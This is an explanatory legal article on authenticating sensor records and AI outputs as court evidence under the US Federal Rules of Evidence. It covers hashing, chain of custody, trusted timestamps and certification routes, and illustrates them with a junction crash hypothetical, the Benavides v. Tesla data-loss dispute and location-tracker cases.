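# Sensor records and AI outputs as court evidence: authentication, and what content provenance would have to add

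## What a court needs to know about a machine-made record

Machine-generated evidence is information that a device or computer program produced and that a party offers in court to prove a fact. Most of it is sensor records, which are data that a device writes automatically from a physical measurement, such as speed, position, heart rate or light. Courts and insurers have relied on vehicle data, location logs and camera footage for years. A newer kind is AI output, which is text, an image, a score or a decision that a trained model produced. The Federal Rules of Evidence govern both kinds in US federal courts. Congress enacted the rules in 1975, and the official text, with amendments up to 1 December 2024, is in the House Committee on the Judiciary's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025). State courts apply their own rules, many of which are close to the federal ones.

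Suppose one car hit another at a junction. A module in the first car stored its speed for the few seconds before the impact, and an investigator later copied the file to a laptop. The last reading before braking was 71 miles per hour, on a road with a limit of 45. The driver of the second car was injured and wants the jury to see that reading. She is the proponent, the party offering the evidence, and the first driver is the opponent, the party resisting it.

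A speed reading from a car's crash recorder could mislead a jury in four ways. The first is a failure of integrity, where a bad copy or a deliberate edit has changed the file since the crash. The second is a mistake about origin, meaning which device made the record and when. An intact file may belong to another car, or to an earlier bump that the same module also stored, and the date can be hard to establish because many crash recorders count ignition cycles and store no calendar date. The third is poor reliability, where the device recorded the wrong speed. Cars commonly calculate speed from the rotation of the wheels or the transmission, so oversized tyres or wheels that lock in a skid make the logged speed too low. The fourth is a faulty inference from a correct reading, which can be strong evidence of speeding but doesn't show who was driving.

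Answering one of these four questions doesn't answer the other three. A file can be bit-for-bit identical to what the module wrote and still contain the wrong speed, and the speed can be correct even if nobody can account for the file's history.

### How the federal rules divide the work

The judge decides whether an item is admissible (whether the jury may see it), and the jury then decides its weight (how much to believe it). An opponent who fails to keep an item out can make much the same points to the jury, because Rule 104(e) preserves each party's right to introduce evidence about weight and credibility.

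The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on ESI Evidence & Admissibility, Second Edition* (2020) starts from *Lorraine v. Markel American Insurance Co.* (2007), in which Judge Paul Grimm set out the tests that electronic evidence must pass to be admitted. The item must be relevant and authentic. It must not be hearsay, or must fit an exception. It must satisfy the rule that prefers originals, and the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion must not substantially outweigh its value as proof. Failing any of these tests keeps the item out. The tests can apply before trial, as they did in *Lorraine*, where Grimm rejected unauthenticated documents from both sides at summary judgment. A speed log usually satisfies the originals rule, because Rule 1001(d) treats any printout that accurately reflects the stored data as an original.

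Authentication means showing that an item is what its proponent says it is. Rule 901(a) requires the proponent to produce "evidence sufficient to support a finding" that it is. If the item is a log said to come from a particular car, the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find that it did. The Sedona Conference describes this barrier as not particularly high. The proof needed also depends on what the proponent claims. "This is the file the investigator copied from the module" takes less proof than "this is how fast the car was going".

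The low threshold comes from the link between authenticity and relevance. *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead* (Berman, 2026) quotes the original 1972 committee note, which gives the example of a letter that proves no admission by the supposed sender unless that person wrote or authorised it. Similarly, a speed log from another car proves nothing about this crash. Rule 104(b) covers evidence whose relevance depends on such a fact, and it sets the same test of whether a jury could find that fact.

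Most other questions of admissibility fall under Rule 104(a), which sets a stricter standard than Rule 104(b). Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, traces both standards to the Supreme Court. In *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987), the Court held that Rule 104(a) requires the judge to find a fact more likely than not, the standard known as a preponderance of the evidence. In *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), it held that Rule 104(b) requires only that a jury could reasonably make that finding.

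The difference between the two standards can decide a case. Suppose the only link between the log and the car is a tow-yard employee who thinks he pulled the module from the silver saloon. The judge puts the odds that he is right at 40 per cent. If a reasonable jury could still believe him, the log satisfies Rule 901. If the judge had the same doubt about whether an expert's method was sound, the judge would have to exclude the expert's opinion. Apart from privilege, the rules of evidence do not bind a judge deciding a Rule 104(a) question, so the judge may read an engineer's letter that no jury could see. The jury, by contrast, makes the final decision on authenticity and may use only admissible evidence, as the Sedona Conference points out.

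The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) would write the preponderance standard into Rule 104(a) and replace Rule 104(b) with a single test for all relevance questions. U.S. Courts is taking public comments until 15 February 2027. The draft would keep Rule 901's low threshold because, according to the committee note, the jury is in as good a position as the judge on some questions and runs little risk of being misled. That reasoning fits the tow-yard witness, whom jurors can assess as well as any judge, but it fits software much less well, because a juror looking at "71" on a page cannot tell whether the program behind it calculates correctly.

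Rule 901 nonetheless contains a test of accuracy. Rule 901(b) lists ten examples of sufficient proof, such as the testimony of a witness with knowledge and an item's distinctive characteristics. The ninth, Rule 901(b)(9), is evidence describing a process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". The law professor Edward Imwinkelried has called for its repeal. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a 2026 essay in the *Texas Law Review*, he objects that the other examples identify a particular item, while this one validates a system that can produce any number of items. Daniel Capra, the scholar who drafts for the rules committee, agreed that the provision mixes authenticity with reliability but advised keeping it, partly for the sake of simple devices such as electric scales. Imwinkelried's reasoning is stronger. While the provision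 stands, a proponent can satisfy it with proof of accuracy that would not meet the preponderance standard, and courts have applied it inconsistently. A proponent may not even need proof, because the original committee note, which Justia reproduces, leaves a judge free to take judicial notice of a system's accuracy, meaning to accept it as beyond reasonable dispute.

Rule 902 lists items that need no authenticating witness, and three of its entries matter for machine records. Rule 902(11) covers regularly kept business records, Rule 902(13) covers records from an electronic process that produces an accurate result, and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file. Under each, a written certification signed by a qualified person can replace live testimony. The proponent must give written notice before trial and make the record and the certification available for inspection. A certification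 under Rule 902(13) establishes only authenticity, and the committee note to that rule expressly allows the opponent to object that the information is unreliable.

Courts examine reliability most fully under Rule 702, which governs expert witnesses. The proponent must show the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's knowledge will help the jury, the testimony is based on sufficient facts or data, the principles and methods are reliable, and the opinion reflects a reliable application of them to the case. The words "more likely than not" were added in 2023 because, as Furman recounts, many courts had been leaving these requirements to the jury as matters of weight. Rule 702 is written for witnesses, so it applies to a crash analyst who uses the log to work out whether the car could have stopped in time, but not clearly to a technician who prints out a result without knowing how the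 system reached it. Draft Rule 707 would close that gap for AI outputs, but the committee held it back in May 2026, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

| Question about the speed log | Main rules | What the proponent must show |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | 901(a), 902(14) | Enough for a reasonable jury to find that this is the file the module wrote |
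| Origin | 901(a), 902(13) | Enough for a reasonable jury to find that it came from this car and this crash |
| Reliability | 901(b)(9) or 902(13), if the proponent chooses that route; 702, if an expert relies on the log | An accurate process, to the low standard; under 702, reliable methods, more likely than not. Outside these routes, mostly a matter of weight |
| Inference | 401, 403; 702 for an expert's conclusion | Some tendency to make a disputed fact more or less probable, which unfair prejudice or confusion does not substantially outweigh |

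### Why a reading is usually not hearsay

Hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial or hearing that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. The rules exclude it unless an exception applies. Rule 801(a) limits a "statement" to a person's assertion, and Rule 801(b) defines the declarant as the person who made it. No person asserted that the car was doing 71. A circuit counted pulses and a program recorded a number, so the record is not hearsay.

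Writing the code in advance does not count as making the assertion, because the definition requires intention and the programmer intended no assertion about this car on this evening. The programmer's mistakes are a reliability problem. For AI outputs, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules reaches the same result by a different argument. Furman writes that the hearsay rule likely does not apply because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

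That is a sound reason not to extend the hearsay rule to machine records, but it leaves the opponent without the safeguards that apply to a human witness. A human witness swears an oath and risks prosecution for lying, and cross-examination tests whether the witness saw clearly, remembers correctly, is being honest and means what the words suggest. A recorder can go wrong in comparable ways. Its sensor may be faulty, its memory corrupted or its software altered, or someone may read its kilometres per hour as miles per hour. The opponent cannot cross-examine the recorder about any of these errors.

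Because a raw speed log is not hearsay, the party opposing it also lacks two lesser protections that apply only to hearsay. Under Rule 803(6), the usual exception for a business record written by an employee, the opponent can defeat the exception by showing that the source or the method of preparation lacks trustworthiness. Rule 806 lets a party attack the credibility of an absent declarant as if that person had testified.

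The opponent can still question whoever installed the machine, serviced it or copied its data, call an expert, or produce other readings that contradict the one in dispute. The committee note to draft Rule 707 accepts methods of this kind but still calls the loss of cross-examination "a concern", and it suggests that judges consider telling jurors that machines make errors. For a simple instrument the loss may be small, because anyone with access to the car can drive it over a measured distance and compare the log with a stopwatch. But the opponent may not have that access, since a manufacturer or an insurer may have the car.

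The hearsay rule applies again when a person reports the reading. If the investigator writes "the module showed 71", that sentence is a human assertion and needs its own hearsay exception. In criminal cases the Constitution adds another limit. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert violated the defendant's right to confront witnesses by telling the jury the testimonial statements of an analyst who was not in court.

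### Records that store, measure or infer

Some machine records only store what a person entered, such as a tyre size a mechanic types into a garage's system or the answers a policyholder gives on an online claim form. That person is the declarant, so the hearsay rules apply to what they wrote, and the main doubt is whether they were right.

Other records, such as speed logs, satellite positions and temperature readings, are measurements. An instrument converts a physical signal into a number by a fixed procedure. These records have no declarant, and the doubts about them concern calibration, wear and the conditions on the day. Comparison with an independent instrument can usually resolve those doubts.

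A third group of records consists of conclusions that no sensor registered but a program inferred from data. Examples include a facial-recognition score, a dashboard camera's warning that the driver was drowsy, and, from Furman, a program's comparison of two works of art for similarity. There is still no declarant, so the hearsay rule does not help, but the output resembles an expert's opinion more than a thermometer reading. Its reliability can depend on the developer's training examples and how closely they resemble the case in court. Often, as with drowsiness, there is no independent instrument to check the output against.

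The line between measuring and inferring is blurred. A car calculates its speed from wheel rotation, and a watch estimates heart rate from light reflected by the skin. A more useful test is whether someone can explain how the device turns the signal into a number and check the result against an independent measurement. If so, the record is close enough to a measurement for ordinary authentication methods to work. One download from a car can contain information a person entered (the tyre size), a measurement (the speed) and an inference (the drowsiness warning). A lawyer who authenticates "the vehicle data" as a single exhibit invites the jury to trust the warning as much as the speed, even though only the speed warrants that trust.

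### Hashes, signatures and signing certificates

Cryptography can help answer two questions about a record, those of integrity and origin. A hash is a short fixed-length value that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash, and with a sound method nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same hash. Matching hashes therefore show that two copies are identical, but they don't show what happened to the file before someone computed the first hash.

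A digital signature adds a link between the file and a signer. The signer has two mathematically related keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone may have. Signing software computes the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. A valid signature shows that the file has not changed since signing and that the signer had access to the private key, but it does not reveal who the signer was.

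A signing certificate names the signer. In it, an issuer vouches, for a stated period, that a public key belongs to a particular device, program or organisation. If the private key leaks, the issuer can withdraw, or revoke, the certificate. The name is only as reliable as the issuer's checks and the owner's care with the key. Content credentials in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, use the same three parts.

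Signing a log does not make the measurement in it accurate. If the car's owner had fitted oversized tyres, a module that signed every log would have signed a speed that was too low, and the signature would still have been valid.

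## Preserving a sensor record: hashing and chain of custody

A hash or signature protects a speed log only from the moment someone computes it. By then the car may have overwritten part of the log or sent a fuller copy to its manufacturer. Forensic examiners therefore first find every place the data is stored, then stop the devices from overwriting it, copy it without altering it, and hash the copy. After that, they record each transfer and hash the file again before anyone relies on it.

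The international standard for this work is ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012). In the standard, "collection" means taking the physical device and "acquisition" means copying its data. The examiner's work must be auditable (an outsider can check it), repeatable (the same tools give the same result), reproducible (different tools also give that result) and justifiable. The standard does not prescribe particular tools, and it leaves admissibility to national law.

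The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a US body of forensic specialists, publishes more detailed guidance. In April 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) added SWGDE's guides on connected devices and cloud data to its registry of forensic standards. None of this guidance binds a court, but an examiner who departs from it can expect to be asked why.

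### Finding the data and keeping it from changing

The module that stored the speed is only one source of evidence. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Vehicle Infotainment and Telematics Systems* (2024) tells examiners to gather key fobs, dashboard cameras, toll passes, plug-in diagnostic devices and phones, and warns that a crash may have thrown parts clear of the car. The infotainment unit is often worth examining because it may have logged when doors opened, which phones connected and when the car set its clock by satellite. A clock entry can help date a crash that the recorder identified only by ignition cycle, and a phone connection is some evidence of who was in the car.

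The manufacturer or another company may also have data on its servers. The injured driver's lawyer cannot copy those servers, but can send a preservation letter that names the car, the time and each type of data.

Examiners need to copy data quickly because many logs have a fixed size and overwrite themselves within hours or days, as SWGDE warns in its *Position on Timely Preservation via Digital Acquisition* (2025). Disconnecting a device from the network doesn't stop its own clean-up routines. A restart or a loss of power can make data unrecoverable, and some phones restart themselves after a set period, which locks their contents. An examiner should therefore copy such a phone promptly and keep it charged until then.

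Cars need different treatment. Their modules draw power even with the ignition off, and opening a door can wake them, so a police officer who searches the car for fingerprints may destroy data without touching a screen. For most cars and trucks, SWGDE advises this sequence:

1. Photograph or write down anything on the displays, and note how far the car's clock differs from the correct time.
2. Switch the car off, get out with all the key fobs and put them in a container that blocks radio signals.
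3. Close all the doors, open the driver's door for five seconds, close it and wait about two minutes.
4. Disconnect the battery, once the displays and lights have gone off and stayed off.

### Copying, hashing and logging

Examiners prefer to take an image of the storage medium where they can. An image is a bit-for-bit copy of the whole medium, including deleted data that the device has not yet overwritten, while an ordinary copy contains only the files that the device lists. Examiners connect the medium through a write blocker, which lets a computer read the medium but not write to it.

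An examiner cannot always take a forensic image. Some vehicle systems give up their data only while installed in the car, others only after removal, and in some cases the examiner can only photograph the screen. *Forensic Acquisition and Analysis of Unsupported Lexus Infotainment Modules* (2026) reports that crashed cars increasingly contain units that commercial forensic tools do not support, and describes a way to bypass the security lock on one maker's memory cards. The examiner should record which method they used and what data it could not reach.

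The examiner then immediately hashes the copy and records the value, so that anyone who uses the copy later can hash it again and compare. The hash identifies the copy rather than the device. Two images of a running infotainment unit, taken ten minutes apart, will usually have different hashes because the unit keeps writing data. An examiner also can't tell from the hash whether a faulty tool skipped part of the memory, because the tool would hash the incomplete copy. That is a reason to ask how the examiner tested the tool. HSToday's *NIST Publishes Review of Digital Forensic Methods* describes a draft NIST review that recommended a more structured approach to such testing.

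A custody log records who held the item, when, and what they did with it. For the car in the junction crash, it might look like this:

| When | Who | What happened | SHA-256 begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10:20 | Investigator | Removed the module at the tow yard; photographed its serial number and the car's identification number | None yet |
| 3 March, 14:05 | Investigator | Imaged the module through a write blocker | 9c41e07a |
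| 4 March, 09:00 | Investigator to laboratory | Handed over the sealed module and a drive holding the image | 9c41e07a |
| 12 October, 11:30 | Crash analyst | Opened a working copy of the image | 9c41e07a |

With the photographs on the first line, the proponent would not have had to rely on a tow-yard employee who only thinks he remembers the right car. The matching hash values cover the period from 14:05 on 3 March, and a qualified person can certify the match in writing under Rule 902(14). For the hours between 10:20 and 14:05, the proponent has only the investigator's word and the photographs.

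### What a matching hash shows

If the analyst's hash matches the investigator's, the contents of the two files are identical. The Netherlands Forensic Institute (2018) explains that the number and position of a file's zeros and ones determine its hash. Renaming a file therefore leaves its hash unchanged, and the hash can't reveal changes to the name and dates that a computer stores outside the file.

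A hash match is also reliable only if the original hash has been kept secure, because anyone who can replace both the file and the recorded hash can make them match. For this reason, SWGDE's *Position on the Use of MD5 and SHA1 Hash Algorithms*, approved in 2019, makes secure storage of the hash a condition of relying on it.

Coincidence is not a realistic explanation for matching hashes. SHA-256 has 2^256 possible values, so the chance that two different files share one is 1 in 2^256. Among n files there are about n²/2 pairs, so the chance of at least one accidental match is about n²/2^257. For a trillion files, that is 10^24 divided by 2.3 × 10^77, or roughly 4 × 10^-54.

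Even with MD5, an older method with only 2^128 possible hashes, the odds that any two of a trillion different files share a hash by accident are about 1.5 × 10^-15. MD5 is weak against deliberate collisions, which are pairs of different files built to share a hash. Researchers published a practical way to build them for MD5 in 2004 and produced the first for SHA-1, another old method, in 2017. These attacks require the attacker to construct both files. They do not let anyone make a different file that matches the hash of an existing one, which would be a preimage attack.

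SWGDE therefore rejects MD5 and SHA-1 for digital signatures but accepts them for checking that a file has not changed. It still urges everyone to move to the newer SHA-2 and SHA-3 families, the first of which includes SHA-256. In 2019 SWGDE knew of no successful attack on either family. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier called the draft of SWGDE's position technically correct, for the same reason, in *MD5 and SHA-1 Still Used in 2018* (2018).

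The reliability of an old exhibit with only an MD5 value depends on who could have prepared the file before it was first hashed. If a police examiner imaged a car's module in 2012, a cheat would have had to plant a specially built log in the module beforehand, which is far-fetched. If a party supplied the file, that party could have built two versions with the same MD5 value, offered the harmless one for hashing and swapped in the other later. The custodian of an old exhibit should compute a SHA-256 value now and record it beside the MD5 value. The new value will reveal any later change to the file, but the court still depends on the MD5 value for the earlier years.

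### One hash or a tree of hashes

Suppose the car also kept a log of the hour before the crash, with one speed reading per second, or 3,600 readings. A single SHA-256 value for the file protects all of them, but nobody can check one reading against it without having the other 3,599. That is a drawback if the rest of the log reveals private information, such as where the driver had been. If one bit is corrupted, the check fails for the whole file without showing where the damage is.

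A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, avoids both problems. A program hashes each reading together with its time. It then joins the 3,600 hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, leaving 1,800 values, then 900, 450, 225 and so on. If a level has an odd number of values, the last one moves up unchanged. After 12 rounds one value remains, the root, which the investigator records like an ordinary hash. If they also keep the hashes of the individual readings, they can later find which reading changed.

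To prove that the log recorded the car doing 71 at 17:42:09, the proponent discloses that reading and the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The opponent hashes the reading, joins the result to the first neighbour, hashes the pair and repeats this with each neighbour up the tree. If the last value equals the recorded root, that reading was in the log when the investigator computed the root. The proof needs at most 12 hashes, or 384 bytes, because 12 rounds of pairing cover up to 2^12 = 4,096 readings.

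In a speed log, the next second's reading has perhaps 150 plausible values, so anyone who receives its hash can try them all until one matches. Hashing each reading together with a secret random number prevents this. Single-reading proofs also let a proponent pick out the worst second of the hour, so the opponent should ask for the readings around it. Where both sides will see the whole log anyway, as in most crash cases, one hash for the file is simpler and just as good.

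### Adding a trusted timestamp

A hash in the investigator's notebook doesn't show when it was written there, but a trusted timestamp can supply independent evidence of the time. Under the usual protocol, RFC 3161, the investigator sends the hash, but not the log, to a timestamp service. The service adds the time from its own clock, uses its private key to sign the hash and the time together, and returns them in a small file called a token. Anyone can later check the signature against the service's signing certificate and compare the hash in the token with the hash of the log. To backdate the log, the investigator would need the service's help or its private key.

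The timestamp token shows that the log existed by a certain time, but not when it was created. If the token is dated 14:07 on 3 March, someone could have written the log at 14:06. A timestamp from the day of the crash is therefore much stronger evidence than one from the week before trial. The token must also stay tied to the file, which is a problem for C2PA content credentials whose timestamps someone can replace.

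### Fabrication before the first hash

A hash and a custody record can show that a file has not changed since collection, but not that it was authentic to begin with. If a driver typed 3,600 invented speeds into a spreadsheet, hashed the file, bought a timestamp and gave it to a lawyer who logged every transfer, the hash, timestamp and custody log would all pass verification. Dashti (2026) makes the same point about video at the International Criminal Court in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*. A wholly synthetic video can have a coherent history of upload and preservation.

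Someone with no stake in the case should copy the record directly from the device as soon as possible after the event. The proponent should also keep the device so that the opponent's expert can make a second copy. A fabricator would then have to alter the device as well as the file, which is usually much harder.

### When the manufacturer is also the defendant

These precautions assume that the injured party can get the data. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the fullest record of the crash was on the defendant's servers. On 25 April 2019, George McGee's Tesla Model S hit a parked car in Key Largo, Florida, while its Autopilot driver-assistance system was in use. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo. Within about three minutes, according to Electrek (2025), the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" containing video, crash-recorder data and traffic from the car's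 internal network. Tesla's servers acknowledged receipt, and the car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do.

*Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, by the reporters Thadani and Siddiqui, describes an early chance to recover the snapshot. About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took the car's media unit and its Autopilot computer to a Tesla service centre. A technician put data on the investigator's thumb drive and told him the data was corrupted. The technician attested that he never switched on the Autopilot computer, which held the snapshot, but Tesla later withdrew that account and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Switching on the computer was risky because doing so starts automatic processes, including software updates, that can overwrite deleted files.

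The plaintiffs began asking Tesla for the crash data in May 2023. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), Tesla said it had searched its servers using two identifiers, one for the Autopilot computer and one for the trip. It found some video and diagnostic logs but no snapshot, and concluded that the car had never sent one. In August 2024 the plaintiffs obtained both units from the Highway Patrol.

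Thadani and Siddiqui report that Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker advising the plaintiffs, known as greentheonly, objected strongly, and the parties eventually agreed on terms for him to access the data. He found the snapshot in a forensic copy within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla's servers had received it. Tesla then admitted that it had had the data from the start.

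A hash shows that a copy is unchanged, but not that it is complete. If the Highway Patrol investigator in *Benavides* had hashed his thumb drive in 2019, every later check would have matched, but the snapshot would still have been missing. The plaintiffs recovered the missing data because the physical computer had survived and their expert worked from a copy that included deleted material.

After the snapshot was recovered, the parties still disagreed about what it proved. In the annotated video that the jury saw, the car detected a vehicle at about 170 feet and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the car's speed as about 62 miles per hour. At that speed, it would cover 116 feet in about 1.3 seconds. Tesla's lawyer argued that the video showed an attentive driver would have had time to react,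 while the plaintiffs' lawyer argued from the same footage that the car had failed to warn the driver.

A party in the plaintiffs' position should ask how the manufacturer searched, under which identifiers, and whether its servers log what they receive. It should also secure the physical modules before anyone switches them on, and agree in writing on who will copy them. An outside timestamp on each upload would also help. If the car had sent the snapshot's hash to an independent service in 2019, Tesla could hardly have concluded that no snapshot existed, although the hash could not have replaced the data if every copy had been lost. Physical recovery may become a weaker safeguard, because greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

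### The consequences of missing or lost data

The *Benavides* plaintiffs asked for a default judgment, or at least an order treating the car as defective. Judge Beth Bloom refused both in April 2025. A default judgment under Rule 37(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers disobeyed discovery orders, requires wilfulness or bad faith, prejudice to the other side, and a finding that no lesser sanction would be enough. Bloom was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy anything, and the plaintiffs had the data three months before trial. She called the failure negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' fees and costs for recovering and analysing the snapshot.

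In a separate Florida case over internal test records, a state judge granted sanctions against Tesla after finding that it had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two discovery orders, CleanTechnica (2025) reports.

The missing data may have hurt Tesla more with the jury than with the judge. An Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. This testimony is hard to reconcile with Bloom's finding that the data was on Tesla's servers all along, unless the deletion missed some of the files. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions the suggestions of deletion when discussing the punitive award,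 but nobody can tell how much they influenced the jurors.

Tesla objected that the evidence about hidden or lost data was "highly prejudicial but irrelevant", according to Fortune (2025). Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), last updated in July 2026, lists the appeal as pending.

Rule 37(e) applies when electronic data that a party should have preserved for litigation is lost because the party failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and the data cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure the harm, such as letting the jury hear about the loss. Only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the data may the judge tell jurors to presume that it was unfavourable (an adverse inference) or enter a default judgment.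 In *Incardone v. Royal Caribbean Cruises Ltd* (2019), for example, a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the plaintiffs sought an adverse inference over surveillance footage that the cruise line's system had overwritten.

Automatic overwriting makes intent difficult to prove, because the system would have erased the data whether or not anyone had sued. A prompt preservation letter that identifies specific data as evidence, such as one car's data from one evening, makes intent easier to prove, because a company that has read it will find it harder to explain later deletion as routine.

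## Getting a sensor record admitted

The injured driver now has a sealed module, an image of its memory and a hash recorded on 3 March. She still has to authenticate the log before a jury can see it, and she can do that with live testimony, a written certification or both. Her choice will depend on cost and on what the first driver is likely to dispute.

### Five routes

The most familiar route is testimony from a witness with knowledge, under Rule 901(b)(1). The investigator can describe removing the module, photographing its serial number and copying its memory, and the other side can cross-examine. This testimony works well for establishing the record's origin and integrity, but it does less to establish reliability, because someone can copy a module's memory competently without knowing how the module measures speed.

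Rule 901(b)(9) instead allows evidence about the process. A witness explains how the module turns wheel rotation into a stored speed and why the result can be trusted. This suits an unfamiliar device or a case where the opponent disputes the recorded speed. On its own, though, the rule calls for a live witness, as the federal prosecutors Levy and Haried note in *Practical Considerations When Using New Evidence Rule 902(13)* (2019).

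Calling a live witness to authenticate a record wastes money if nobody seriously doubts the record. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) gives the example of Chelsea Manning's 2013 court-martial, where the prosecution offered a screen capture from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The judge held that the capture was not a business record and would admit it only if the archive's custodian travelled from San Francisco to Maryland to authenticate it. Rule 902(13), in force since December 2017, lets a proponent make the Rule 901(b)(9) showing with a signed certificate instead of a live witness.

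Rule 902(11) is older and covers business records. A custodian or other qualified person certifies that someone with knowledge made the record, or supplied the information in it, at about the time of the event, that the business kept it in the course of its regular activity, and that making such records was its regular practice. The signer need not vouch for accuracy, so this is the easiest certificate for a fleet operator or an insurer to give. The requirement of "someone with knowledge" is hard to apply when a sensor recorded the event, but courts do treat computer data as business records. The rule doesn't help with a module pulled from a private car, because no business kept its contents. Even a company's own records qualify only to the extent that the company relies on them. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), the Third Circuit accepted this route for Facebook's records of which accounts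 had exchanged messages and when, but not for the messages themselves, because Facebook neither checked nor relied on what its users wrote.

Rule 902(14) covers only the copy. Its main benefit is that when one person copied the data and another examined it, the person who made the copy does not have to testify. If a technician in San Diego copies a phone and certifies the matching hash, only the colleague in Atlanta who studied the copy has to testify.

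A proponent can combine these routes. In *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, Joseph suggests using Rule 902(11) and Rule 902(13) certifications together where a company both keeps the records and runs the system. For the junction crash, the best combination is a Rule 902(14) certification of the copy, a Rule 902(13) certification of the module's measuring process, and live testimony from a crash analyst. The certifications may satisfy the judge, but Levy and Haried expect jurors to find a person more convincing than a piece of paper.

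States are moving the same way. In January 2026, the Arkansas Supreme Court's *In re Amendments to Rule 902 of the Arkansas Rules of Evidence* (2026) aligned the state's rule with the federal one, including for electronically generated records.

### Who signs, what they certify and when

The rules require a "qualified person" but don't specify who must employ that person. In an example from Levy and Haried, an FBI agent who once worked as a network engineer could certify a pharmacy's web-server log. This matters in vehicle cases, where the people who know the system best may work for the defendant.

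The Sedona Conference adds that a signer who would not qualify as an expert under Rule 702 can certify only what they know first-hand, and that if it takes several people to explain a system, each of them must sign. The party's lawyer is usually the wrong person to sign. In *La Force v. Gosmith* (2017), a federal court in California found an attorney's declaration about printed web pages insufficient under Rule 902(13).

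The committee note requires the certificate to contain enough information to authenticate the record if the signer gave it as testimony. According to Joseph, that means the signer's qualifications, the substance of the testimony they would give, and the steps they followed to produce the exhibit. A less familiar device needs an explanation, but a bare assertion that the system is accurate may be enough for a familiar technology. Levy and Haried think one or two sentences will usually do for the log that Windows keeps of every USB drive plugged in.

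The rules require "reasonable" written notice but don't specify a number of days. Joseph advises asking the judge to set a date for notice in the scheduling order, or otherwise giving plenty of time, because the opponent may need to hire an expert. In *Second Order on Pretrial Motions* (2026), a federal judge in Washington State found notice adequate because the defendant had a fair opportunity to inspect the records and prepare a challenge.

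The Sedona Conference warns that in civil cases, once a party discloses its trial exhibits, the other side generally has 14 days to object or lose the objection. A valid certification also shifts the burden of going forward to the opponent, who must then give the judge some reason for doubt, but the burden of proof stays with the proponent.

A certification settles only authenticity, so a record may not be admitted even if no one challenges its certification. In *United States v. Harris* (2025), the judge in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of West Virginia had "no intention of admitting the records merely because" they came with Rule 902(11) certifications. A certification can prove, for example, that one phone sent a text message to another at 9:52, but it cannot overcome a hearsay objection if the message reads "Tammy told me she saw Dan shoot him".

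Prosecutors must also respect the defendant's right to confront witnesses. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a laboratory analyst's sworn certificate about a drug test violated that right, but it distinguished a clerk's certificate that merely authenticates a copy of a record. Levy and Haried conclude that a certificate is safe if it authenticates the machine's result and risky if it interprets that result. A prosecutor who expects a sceptical judge therefore has to add detail about the system without explaining the data. The prosecutor can reduce the risk by showing the certificate only to the judge and calling a witness for the jury.

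### Why a tracker got in and a truck log did not

Two rulings show how much the admission of location data depends on the kind of knowledge a witness has. The first is the Eighth Circuit's *United States v. Robert Gafford* (2025). Gafford was a rural mail carrier in Missouri, and Karen Ressel was a customer on his route whose mail kept disappearing. She put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope addressed to herself, mailed it and tracked it on her phone to what turned out to be Gafford's home.

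Gafford argued that Ressel could not lay a foundation under Rule 901(b)(9) because she did not know how the AirTag worked internally. The appeals court disagreed. She had used the device to locate her children and found it reliable. Before setting her trap, she had mailed it to her brother-in-law and tracked it to his house.

The opinion describes the AirTag as a GPS device, but an AirTag has no satellite receiver. It sends a Bluetooth signal, and nearby Apple devices report where they detected it. The mistake did no harm because Ressel had tested the result, and the test was equally good whatever the mechanism. One successful delivery is still weak evidence, since a tracker that relies on passing phones may do worse on an empty country road. That weakness mattered little here because postal agents later stopped Gafford and found a separate test letter in his glove compartment.

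The Second Circuit was similarly lenient in *United States v. Castillo* (2023). The defendant challenged screenshots from Apple's Find My iPhone program, arguing that the witness had seldom used the program and had not checked its results against known positions. The court rejected the challenge.

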